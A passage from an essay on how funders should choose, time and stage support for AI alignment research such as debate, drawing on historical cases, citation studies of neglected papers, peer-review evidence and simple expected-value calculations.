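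| Neural networks | A training method at first, then data and parallel chips | Partly; some experts blamed the idea | The US Navy, Bell Labs, a Canadian institute | Backpropagation and network designs |
| Quantum error correction | Qubits with low enough error rates | Yes, as a number | US agencies, later companies | The theorem, and codes that tolerate more errors |
| Cyc | Supposedly, enough hand-written rules | They thought so | A company consortium, government, customers | Rules and reasoning software, but no self-directed learning |

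Richardson and Gallager needed very little money to produce work that others used decades later, and people with other aims built most of the expensive tools it required. An alignment funder is in a similar position, because AI companies will build more capable models anyway. The funder can pay for what those companies won't supply, such as better rules for debate or tests of human judges.

We can also ask the five questions drawn from the historians and philosophers of science about these cases. Below, we answer them as of dates when the outcome was still unknown.

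| Question | Richardson, 1922 | Parity-check codes, 1963 | Neural networks, 1990 | Quantum error correction, 1998 | Cyc, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the missing ingredient named? | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, but wrongly |
| Could anyone measure the distance? | For computing only | Roughly | No | Yes | Apparently |
| Did partial results improve with it? | No | Yes | Yes | Too early to test | No |
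| Were there predictions to check? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; the main one later failed |
| Was there a stopping result? | No | No | No | Only by implication | No |

In 1990, a funder who asked only what was missing and how far away it was would have preferred Cyc to neural networks, because Lenat could name the missing ingredient and count the rules written so far. But the count measured how much work the team had done, and nobody had shown that Cyc learned better as the number of rules grew. "More capable models" could mislead a funder in the same way if capability rises every year but the judge's accuracy does not.

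Asking the question about partial results would have given the right answer in those two cases. It would have led to rejecting Richardson's work, though, because extra computing did not improve his forecast while the starting data were unbalanced. So if better tools do not help, it is worth running a cheap test for a second cause before giving up, as Kenton and colleagues did with their word limit.

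We can learn little from these cases about choosing a result that would end a project, because hardly anyone chose one. Quantum researchers came closest, since their theory would have had little practical use if error rates had stayed above the threshold. For Cyc, a funder could have used Lenat's own expectation about the mid-1990s as a stopping point, and holding the project to it would have avoided most of the later spending.

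### What chosen cases cannot show

Such a table is easy to fill in when we know how each story ended. Some answers could have been different, such as the "partly" for whether Richardson had named what was missing. A fairer test would give people disguised descriptions of old research projects, without the outcomes, and see whether the five questions helped them pick the ones that later worked.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember Richardson and Gallager because their ideas came back. If another meteorologist in the 1920s had published an equally strange method that never worked, probably nobody would have reconstructed it on a computer. People do remember Cyc, which failed, but it was unusually expensive, ambitious and famous. Most failed methods probably ended when a grant ran out or a student chose another topic.

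A funder therefore cannot use four successes out of five to estimate the odds that debate will work. Estimating how often neglected ideas revive would require a sample chosen without regard to the outcome. The cases also cannot show what more money would have achieved. With a generous sponsor, Richardson might have had a working forecast a few years earlier, or he might have spent the money on thousands of people using slide rules to calculate from unbalanced data.

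## Statistics on neglected work and on how reviewers treat unproven ideas

Citation databases, unlike histories of famous ideas, list forgotten papers along with celebrated ones. Researchers can therefore count "sleeping beauties", papers that went unnoticed for years and then attracted attention. Two well-known counts seem to contradict each other. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, found that only 1.3 in every 10,000 papers were sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, examined over 22 million papers and concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional".

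### Counting revivals

The term comes from van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*. Scientists under evaluation had sometimes claimed that a little-cited paper of theirs was ahead of its time, and van Raan wanted an answer to such claims. About a million papers appeared in 1988. Of these, 48 received at most one citation a year for ten years and then more than 20 over the next four. Another 311 did the same after receiving between one and two citations a year. Across all the definitions in the study, the number of revivals roughly followed

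$$N \propto s^{-2.7}\; c_s^{\,2.5}\; c_w^{-6.6}$$

where $s$ is the length of the sleep in years, $c_s$ the number of citations during it and $c_w$ the number in the four years after it. The last exponent matters most. Someone who requires twice as many citations after the awakening will find only about 1% as many revivals, because $2^{6.6}$ is about 97.

The count by Glänzel and Garfield is just as sensitive to the definition used. It comes from a longer study by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, *Better late than never?*, which tried four definitions on the 450,000 papers in a 1980 index. The table compares the results with the 1988 figures.

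| Study | Early neglect | Later success | Revivals per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Raan | At most 1 citation a year for ten years | More than 20 in the next four years | 0.5 |
| van Raan | Between 1 and 2 a year for ten years | More than 20 in the next four years | 3.1 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 1 in three years | At least 100 by 2000 | 1.7 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 2 in five years | At least 100 by 2000 | 0.6 |
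| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 1 in three years | At least 50, and ten times the journal's average | 1.3 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 2 in five years | At least 50, and ten times the journal's average | 0.4 |

The well-known figure of 1.3 is based on 60 papers that, in the longer study, were rarely cited for three years and then took off. Glänzel and Garfield incorrectly present it as the share of papers that were rarely cited for five years first, a test that only 16 papers passed.

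Ke and colleagues avoided cut-offs altogether. They gave every paper a "beauty coefficient",

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}$$

where $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication and $t_m$ is the year with the most citations. The term $\ell_t$ is what the paper would have received in year $t$ if its citations had risen in a straight line from the first year to the peak. A paper that follows the line scores zero, and a paper that stays far below it for a long time scores high. For example, a paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it peaks at 20, has a $B$ of 90. If it had received two citations in each of the earlier years, its $B$ would be about 40.

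Ke and colleagues deny that sleeping beauties are exceptional, meaning that the coefficients varied smoothly, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. This doesn't imply that major revivals are frequent. A paper needs a $B$ of only 33 to be in the top 1%. One that nobody cites for ten years and that then peaks at eight citations a year scores 36, though hardly anyone would call it a breakthrough. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, have a $B$ of at least 318, which a paper can reach with only 13 citations if they come in the fiftieth year and nobody cited it before then. The sample also left out almost 13 million papers that nobody had ever cited, over a third of the database.

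The studies mostly agree that small revivals are fairly common and large ones are very rare. Van Raan had already remarked that looser limits would give 100 to 1,000 sleeping beauties a year, and that this is still not many out of a million.

A funder considering a neglected idea needs to know how often papers that have already been neglected are revived. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) searched 7.2 million publications and estimated the chance at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no citations in their first five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) used stricter criteria and found that, of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in five years, only 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years, or about one in 19,000.

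Some of these revivals may be luck. Burrell (2005) pointed out in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that if citations arrive at random, a few papers will be cited rarely for a long time and then suddenly often. Ke and colleagues tested a similar idea by shuffling citations among physics papers while keeping the order of dates. The highest coefficient in the shuffled data was 30, while the real data included one of 1,722. This kind of chance can't explain the extreme cases, but it could explain many of the small ones.

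### What a citation count leaves out

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether its method has started to work. The papers that introduced Fisher's exact test and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm both have high beauty coefficients, meaning that their citations surged after a long delay. Scientists had used both methods for decades before the surge, so a funder who relied on citations would have wrongly concluded that the methods did not work yet.

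It would also be a mistake to assume that late recognition always vindicates a paper's original idea. A 1977 paper about how a small group split in two became famous about 30 years later because network scientists used its data as a standard test case. Its theory of conflict had little to do with its fame. Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index began to attract much more attention around 2000, partly because researchers were arguing about the misuse of citation statistics.

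Garfield also wrote an early essay on delayed recognition, in 1980. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), it went largely unnoticed until 2006, after van Raan's paper had made the subject popular under a more memorable name.

Even a real revival may not mean that the early work helped. The most extreme case van Raan found was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years. Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper only afterwards. Physics might have developed in much the same way without the paper, so funding it might not have led to any progress, even though it became a sleeping beauty.

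These rates are poor estimates of the chance that debate will work. Most uncited papers report small results that nobody expects to revive, while debate has attracted steady work since 2018 and researchers know what it still lacks. The rates are more useful for answering a researcher whose only argument is that other people haven't caught up yet, since that is true of very few neglected papers. A better comparison group would be methods that researchers tried, found inadequate and expected to work later, but no citation database identifies them.

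For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. This may be the most useful finding for a funder, because it suggests that specialists in a paper's own field may be the wrong people to ask whether it will become influential. To assess debate, a funder could also consult people who study courtroom procedure or the design of games and markets.

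### Reviewers' scores and later results

If few neglected ideas revive, it would help to know whether experts can identify the ones that will. The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic research in medicine. Panels of scientists score each application, and NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better.

An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 compared these percentiles with what the grants produced. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, had 15% fewer citations on average, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents building on the work. These differences remained after the analysts allowed for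 each applicant's record, so the panels seemed to learn something from the proposals themselves.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now funds few applications with worse percentiles. Among these grants, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in output. If one grant is drawn at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has a 54% chance of having the better percentile. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

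The two analyses are compatible, and the difference between them matters for a small funder. In the reanalysis, a score one percentile point better went with about 9.6 more citations on average, or 96 for ten points, which isn't trivial when half the grants had fewer than 128. However, individual grants varied by around 600 citations for reasons the scores did not capture. An agency comparing a thousand well-scored grants with a thousand others would clearly see the benefit of its reviews, but a funder with 20 grants in each group would find the better-scored group ahead only about two times in three. The real benefit may also be smaller, because scores and citation counts both tended to be better for recent grants, as Fang and colleagues note.

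This evidence has a serious gap. Brookings (2023) points out that researchers outside NIH can study only funded proposals. If panels regularly reject the best unusual ideas, those rejections would not appear in either analysis. Jeremy Berg, a former head of one of the NIH institutes, told Science News that some grants that barely made the cut "turned out to be superstars". Some of the rejected proposals might have done so too.

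### Marking down novelty

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 expert reviewers gave 15 randomly chosen proposals a score out of ten, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

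To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian label every proposal with standard medical keywords, then checked how many keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier papers. The most novel proposal scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

The novelty result is less certain than the study's design suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign reviewers, but they could not randomize novelty, and they had the information they needed for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They controlled for the applicants' publications and the proposals' topics and length, but acknowledge that very novel proposals might really have been worse on average.

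Because reviewers were randomly assigned, there is firmer evidence that they were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. The researchers think experts notice more flaws. Ranking proposals by their closest experts' scores moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. In a field as small as scalable oversight, this could easily decide who gets funded. A debate proposal read by debate researchers would do worse than an equally good proposal on a subject none of the reviewers knew well. Having the same people read everything would not fix this, but a funder could ask reviewers how well they know each topic and compare scores only among those with similar knowledge of the topic they reviewed.

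Averaging reviewers' scores also puts novel ideas at a disadvantage. According to *Choose Your Moments*, novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, and agencies usually rank proposals by the simple average. A proposal with scores of 10, 9 and 3 would rank below one with three scores of 8. We would expect uneven scores like these for a method that might work only on later models, if one reviewer doubts that models will ever be good enough. The funder should find out why that reviewer gave a low score before averaging it with the others.

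A larger and more recent study looked at risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, followed 103,164 NIH grant periods from 1980 to 2015 and recorded which ones NIH renewed. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Results included extreme hits or failures | 9.5 percentage points |
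| Work disrupted earlier research | 11.1 points |
| Investigator moved away from earlier work | 6.9 points |
| Topic differed from what others in the field studied | 4.0 points |

The penalty in the first row is partly what a sensible funder would impose, because a grant that produced nothing counts as "risky" by this measure and is also a poor candidate for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is still too large, since the risky grants that won renewal led to more patent citations than the safe ones. This is some evidence for their view, but a few very successful projects could raise the risky grants' average even if the weakest risky grants that NIH renewed were no better than the weakest safe ones.

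Novel grants in this study were more likely to win renewal, which seems to contradict the medical-school experiment. The results may differ because the two studies measured novelty differently, or because renewal panels can see what the first grant produced, while the medical-school reviewers saw only an idea. Reviewers may distrust novelty until they see some results, and then favor it. If so, the penalty for novelty would fall most heavily on methods like debate in 2018, when nobody could run a proper test.

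### Novel papers are slow to gain recognition

Reviewers who distrust novel work may be right, since much of it fails. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) followed 1,056,936 papers from 2001 over the next 14 years. It classed a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Only 11% of papers made any new combination.

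The most novel 1% of papers in each field had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most cited 1%. If an ordinary paper's chance is 1%, that raises it to about 1.4%, so nearly all highly novel papers still don't reach the most cited 1%. Their citation counts were also 15% more spread out, and they appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors.

The timing matters more for funders. Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be top-cited in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. A funder who judged grants by citations would conclude that novelty is a bad bet after two or three years, but a good one after a decade.

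Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. This fits the pattern among sleeping beauties and is another reason to include reviewers from other fields.

### The demand for preliminary data

NIH panels often want substantial evidence before they fund a project. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), many applicants therefore submit research that is already well advanced. In studies of NIH scores, panels weakly predict the output of projects that are often half-finished, so they may do worse with ideas that have no results yet.

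The same paper describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two that built on earlier work and advised Capecchi to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the money on it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and later shared a Nobel prize for it. People retell the story because the project succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers are wrong. But it shows how a grant for safe projects can end up paying for an unproven one if the funder doesn't check too closely.

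Some grants don't require preliminary data. NIH, for example, created the Katz award for new investigators who want to change direction and have no preliminary data for the new project. To learn whether such awards fund better or worse research, we would have to compare them with ordinary grants to similar scientists, using the same measures of success. Without that comparison, the main argument for waiving the requirement is that some good ideas can't produce preliminary data.

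That argument is strong for a capability-dependent method but easy to abuse. A debate researcher in 2018 could not have shown that language models win debates honestly, but could have supplied a proof, a debate between people or a list of ways the rules might fail. None of these needs an advanced model. A reasonable funder would accept them instead of a successful trial, and would be suspicious of an applicant who said that nothing could be tested yet.

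### Funding that tolerates early failure

Azoulay and colleagues studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a funder that deliberately gives scientists room to fail. HHMI appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds the person, who may drop a project and start another at any time. Reviewers at the first renewal mostly check that the scientist has taken on uncertain new work, and anyone who loses the appointment still gets two more years of funding. NIH typically funds a specified project for three to five years and is less forgiving at renewal.

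The researchers couldn't assign scientists to HHMI at random, so they compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group and tracked changes in each scientist's output. HHMI support was associated with 39% more publications overall and 96% more among the most cited 1%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. This increase makes the result more believable, because a programme that merely picked rising stars should have produced fewer failures.

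The comparison is still open to doubt because HHMI provides money and prestige as well as patience, and a famous affiliation can attract citations by itself. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a small elite. Funders who judge the person instead of the project may also have no track record to go on when a young researcher proposes a new debate protocol.

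The theory behind the study creates a problem for anyone who wants clear stopping rules. In a model by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study, people explore more if the funder rewards long-term success and commits in advance to continuing support after poor early results, even when stopping would by then be the better choice. An alignment funder who promised to stop after one failed experiment would encourage researchers to pick experiments that can't fail.

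The solution may be a late, strict stopping point. HHMI does something similar, since its second review is much more sensitive to performance than its first. A stopping point tied to the debaters' skill, as suggested earlier, would also work this way. Researchers would be free to fail for several years but could not postpone the verdict forever.

A funder can also rely on staff to correct a poor choice later. Programme directors at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, can change a project's milestones or end the project midway. This makes the first decision less important, which helps if reviewers' scores predict as little as the NIH data suggest. But directors must be able to tell a stuck project from one that is merely early. Alignment researchers often can't tell this from their own results, as the experiment with GPT-4 debaters showed.

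### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't separate the good proposals from the very good ones, a funder could choose among them by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH identify the top 20% of applications and pick from those at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe two partial lotteries of this kind. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support early work that might transform a field. Reviewers read short anonymous applications and decide only whether each is viable and potentially transformative, and those that pass go into a draw. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tried a version in which reviewers first funded the few proposals they all agreed were the best, then drew lots among the other strong ones.

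There is little evidence on the results of funding lotteries. In a survey of 126 applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63% found a lottery acceptable for exploratory grants but only 40% favoured it for other kinds, and winners were keener than losers. Panels save time because they no longer rank strong proposals, but applicants in pilot schemes spent as long on writing as before. A simulation suggested that lotteries waste less effort than contests when money is scarce, but that the average quality of the winners is lower. Gigerenzer and colleagues report no trial showing that a lottery led to better science.

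A lottery discards the information in reviewers' scores, and that loss could be large in alignment. The NIH scores were poor at comparing two grants but still carried some information on average. A funder with 15 proposals and a good idea of which three are best has no reason to draw lots.

Lotteries let a funder find out what its grants achieved, because applicants who lose by chance are a fair comparison group. This advantage matters more in a young field. Suppose 60 proposals are too close to call and the funder picks 30 at random. If, three years later, half of the funded methods and a fifth of the unfunded ones had been tested on a new generation of models, the experiment would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting smaller effects would take several rounds. An ordinary grant programme can't provide this evidence, because its rejected applicants differed from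 the funded ones from the start.

### Shorter waits and better measures

Most of these findings come from fields where late recognition does less harm. If biologists take nine years to appreciate a moderately novel paper, medicine loses some time but the paper is still useful. An oversight method that takes nine years to gain recognition may arrive after the systems it was meant for. The wait can be much longer for "sleeping beauties", papers that go largely unnoticed for years before attracting many citations. Many of the top ones gained attention more than 50 years after publication. An alignment funder can't rely on neglected work being recognized in time, which strengthens the case for retesting old ideas on each new generation of models.

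The slow start of novel work may matter less in alignment if funders measure experimental results rather than citations. NIH relies on citations and patents because the health benefits of a single grant are almost impossible to trace. A debate experiment produces a direct result, such as how much more accurate the judge became, and researchers can repeat the experiment within weeks of a new model's release. Citations would be a particularly bad substitute in alignment because researchers publish much of their work in blog posts and company reports, and because a paper that shows a popular method to be unsafe may attract as many citations as one that makes it work.

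Even a direct measure, such as the judge's accuracy on maths problems, is only a proxy for the reliable oversight a funder wants, where the system is more capable than its judge. It is a closer proxy than a citation count, but reviewers could still come to favour whatever improves the score, just as universities came to favour whatever improves citation counts.

The studies of reviewers probably apply to alignment better than the rates of revival do, because they concern how people read proposals, and alignment reviewers are much the same kind of people. But the medical-school experiment covered one disease area at one institution, so its 2.7-point penalty may differ elsewhere. Alignment funders could measure their own penalty if they kept every proposal, including the rejected ones, with each reviewer's score and a forecast of what the method will achieve at a stated level of model capability.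 NIH's outside critics have never had such a record, but a funder starting now could have a useful one within two or three generations of models.

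## Whether to fund now, wait or fund in stages

A record that takes two or three generations of models to build is useful only if the funder still has decisions to make by then. Timing matters for the methods too. Debate could work but be finished too late, or a funder could pay for years of research on it that AI systems could later do in weeks. Whether waiting or funding early is the worse mistake depends mainly on how soon people will need the method and how much of the research AI will be able to do.

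### The case for funding now

Alignment research takes years, and very capable models may arrive before it is done. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, co-founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 with colleagues from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus. The founders think artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may arrive in the next few years, and they find it "unclear whether alignment is on track to be ready on the same timeframe". They are raising money, so they have a reason to stress urgency, but they also admit that all their research bets could fail.

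Later funding can't always make up for lost time, because some work has what Toby Ord calls "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin. In debate, for example, theorists had to discover obfuscated arguments before they could design rules to avoid them, and nobody could train models under those rules until they existed. Resolution's founders add that organisations that share ideas only every six months will get "very few cycles" before superintelligence. If superintelligence were three years away, they would get six cycles.

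Overall, though, Ord thought that research on specific risks was mostly better left until later, because people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that later tools would have made the work easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Of the considerations, Ord was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples suggested a timescale of a couple of years at most.

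Those conclusions assumed plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. If only three years are left, it is much easier to foresee which work will be useful, and a couple of years of work that must be done in sequence takes up most of the time. Ord's reasoning therefore now favours starting direct research much more than it did in 2014.

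### The case for waiting

People who wait will have the real models to work on, and AI to do much of the work. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He proposed that researchers could succeed by "building a system that allows us to bootstrap better alignment techniques", rather than by solving alignment once and for all. Leike wanted people to start work on that system immediately. But a funder who believes the system will arrive has little reason to pay people now for research that the system could do later at a fraction of the cost.

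Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when delay pays off for large computations. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take $N$ months on today's computer and the astronomers wait $s$ months before buying one, they finish after

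$$T = s + N\,2^{-s/18}$$

months. Waiting makes $T$ smaller only if $N$ is more than about 26 months. A 41-month job finishes three months sooner if everyone takes the first year off, but a two-year job should start at once.

The result assumes that the astronomers buy a single computer and keep it. If they could start immediately and move the job to a faster machine whenever one appeared, at no extra cost, the 41-month job would take about 25 months, compared with 38 if they waited a year. Alignment researchers are closer to this situation, because they can switch to a new model as soon as they have access to it. For them, waiting may save a lot of money but is unlikely to save time. *Simulations* (2012), an article on the misuse of computer simulations, also warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

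Even sympathetic readers of Leike's post wanted people to keep doing alignment research. One commenter thought that getting good research out of early AI systems and people doing the research themselves were of comparable importance. AI might become dangerous before it becomes good at alignment, and people who have done a lot of alignment work will be better at recognising when an AI has made progress.

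Another commenter gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes a cipher secure, including the attacks it has to survive. If alignment is similar, AI could take over the design work and people would still need years to learn how to check it. A funder who plans to wait should therefore pay for research on checking in the meantime.

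### Work that helps present models

A funder can avoid relying on predictions about future models by supporting only methods that improve today's models. Askell and colleagues put this idea in the title of their 2021 paper, which called a language assistant "a laboratory for alignment". Testing a method on an existing model reveals mistakes quickly. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers added their word limit on critiques after seeing training go wrong. If they had been writing rules for a model that did not exist yet, they might have believed in a faulty method for years.

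The weakness of this position is that companies already have commercial reasons to improve their current models, so a grant may pay for work that would have happened anyway. Ord lists this among the ways early effort is wasted. Resolution's founders also complain that most of the AI companies' methods work but "do not yield principled insight into if or when they will fail".

Researchers may also lack feedback where they most need it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that physicists gave up their mistaken belief in the ether, a medium supposed to carry light, because experiments eventually exposed the error. Developers can't safely release a superintelligent system to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how far the results apply to situations they can't test. Success with present models is good evidence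 that a method can be made to work, but a funder who required such success would have rejected debate in 2018 and perhaps as late as 2024.

### Spreading the money

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on an idea they all consider second best, because adding people to the best idea has diminishing returns. Suppose ten teams could work on two methods, one with a maximum chance of success of 50% and the other with a maximum of 20%, and each extra team closes 40% of the remaining gap to its method's maximum. Putting all ten teams on the better method gives a 49.7% chance of success. Moving four of them to the weaker method gives a 57% chance that at least one method works, provided the two succeed or fail independently.

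Teams that each want to work on the most promising method will all choose the same one. Kitcher noted that ambition can correct this, since a scientist may prefer a small chance of sole credit to sharing credit for a more likely success. A funder can correct it directly by choosing which methods to support. Because progress depends on how the whole field divides its effort, a small funder may do the most good by putting all its money into one neglected method while larger funders back the favourite.

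*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) examines how scientists choose between theories as results come in, using stomach ulcers as an example. After a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who immediately saw everyone's results sometimes all abandoned the better theory after an unlucky run of data. They did better if they shared less or were stubborn, but if they shared little and were also extremely stubborn, they failed to agree even when the evidence was good. They did best when they disagreed long enough to test both theories and then reached agreement.

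Resolution's founders think that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and they want to support theoretical work that the companies neglect. But they also want their researchers in one building and talking constantly, which in Zollman's model can lead a group to give up on a good idea too early. They try to avoid this by giving each research director a good deal of independence. An outside funder could also keep some money for groups that disagree with Resolution.

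### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers make these choices easier to compare. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of working, costs 10 units, and takes two years to develop. If it works and is ready in time, it is worth 200 units. There is a 25% chance that people will need it in one year, a 50% chance in three years, and a 25% chance in six years.

A funder who pays for everything now will be in time unless the need comes after one year. The expected value is

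$$0.1 \times 200 \times 0.75 - 10 = 5$$

Staged funding does better. Suppose a half-year pilot costs 1 and rejects 60% of the doomed methods and none of the good ones. The funder then pays for full development in only 46% of cases, namely the 10% in which the method is good and 40% of the 90% in which it is doomed. Development ends after two and a half years, still in time for the three-year date, so the value is

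$$15 - 1 - 0.46 \times 10 = 9.4$$

The last option is to wait and pay only if the method is shown to work on capable models. AI-assisted work then has some chance $a$ of finishing in time. The funder pays 10 only in the 10% of cases where the method works, so waiting is worth $20a - 1$. This is more than 9.4 only if $a$ is above 0.52.

These figures may overstate the pilot's value. A pilot that runs on today's models could easily reject a capability-dependent method that would work on later ones, which is the mistake this kind of funder most wants to avoid. Rejecting a good method loses its benefit but saves the cost of developing it. If the pilot rejected 31% of the good methods, it would be worth no more than paying for everything at once. Designing the pilot around the graded measures described earlier should help to avoid such mistakes.

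The half-year delay also happens not to reduce the value of staged funding here. If the middle date were two and a quarter years away instead of three, the pilot would make the method late. Staged funding would then be worth −0.6, while funding at once would still be worth 5.

However, the calculation ignores one advantage of starting early, which is that AI might complete the unfinished work if people need the method after one year. If AI does so with the same probability $a$ and at negligible extra cost, the pilot is worth $9.4 + 5a$, and waiting is better only if $a$ is above 0.69.

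### If the deadline is closer

The one-year date deserves more attention now than it did a year ago. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and concluded that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

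*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also considered a lot of the evidence open to more than one interpretation, and a naive extrapolation is a poor forecast if a bottleneck appears. Still, these findings make a one-year deadline hard to treat as a remote possibility.

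Suppose, then, that the chance of needing the method in one year is 60%, leaving 40% for the two later dates together.

| Choice | One-year chance of 25% | One-year chance of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything now | 5 | −2 |
| Pay for a pilot first | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Wait for capable models | 20*a* − 1 | 20*a* − 1 |
| Waiting beats the pilot if *a* is above | 0.52 | 0.17 |

A closer deadline favours waiting because two-year projects started now usually miss it, so they are worth less. But a closer deadline probably also lowers $a$, because it leaves less time between the arrival of models that can do the research and the moment when people need the results. A funder therefore can't move from the first column to the second and keep the same $a$.

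Changing the project is another option. If the same work took nine months instead of two years, it would meet all three dates, and paying for it now would be worth 10 in every column. When deadlines are short, a funder should therefore ask applicants what they could finish within a year before deciding it is too late to fund them.

### What AI can do for alignment research

AI labour is already very useful in mathematics. Resolution's founders pointed to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an AI model disproved in May 2026, and AI systems have solved more famous problems since. Theorems about debate may soon take little effort to prove. But the founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the mistake in the early version of the prover-estimator theorem was in its definition of stability.

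AI has also become good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including one kind close to alignment, protecting models against adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them on a single graphics chip, and the model decided what to try next. The study compared the models with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

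Efficiency relative to experts has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Suppose a two-year alignment project works like one of the astronomers' computations. If AI labour doubles every three months, a funder who waits seven months before starting will have the result about a year from now. If it doubles every 14.6 months, the best delay is less than three months and saves under a week. The three-month figure covers only one part of research, so planning around it would be rash.

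Jaffe and Sherburn's problems also came with a clear score, which alignment problems rarely have. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see the score. Still, the result suggests that a vague goal makes AI research less efficient. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

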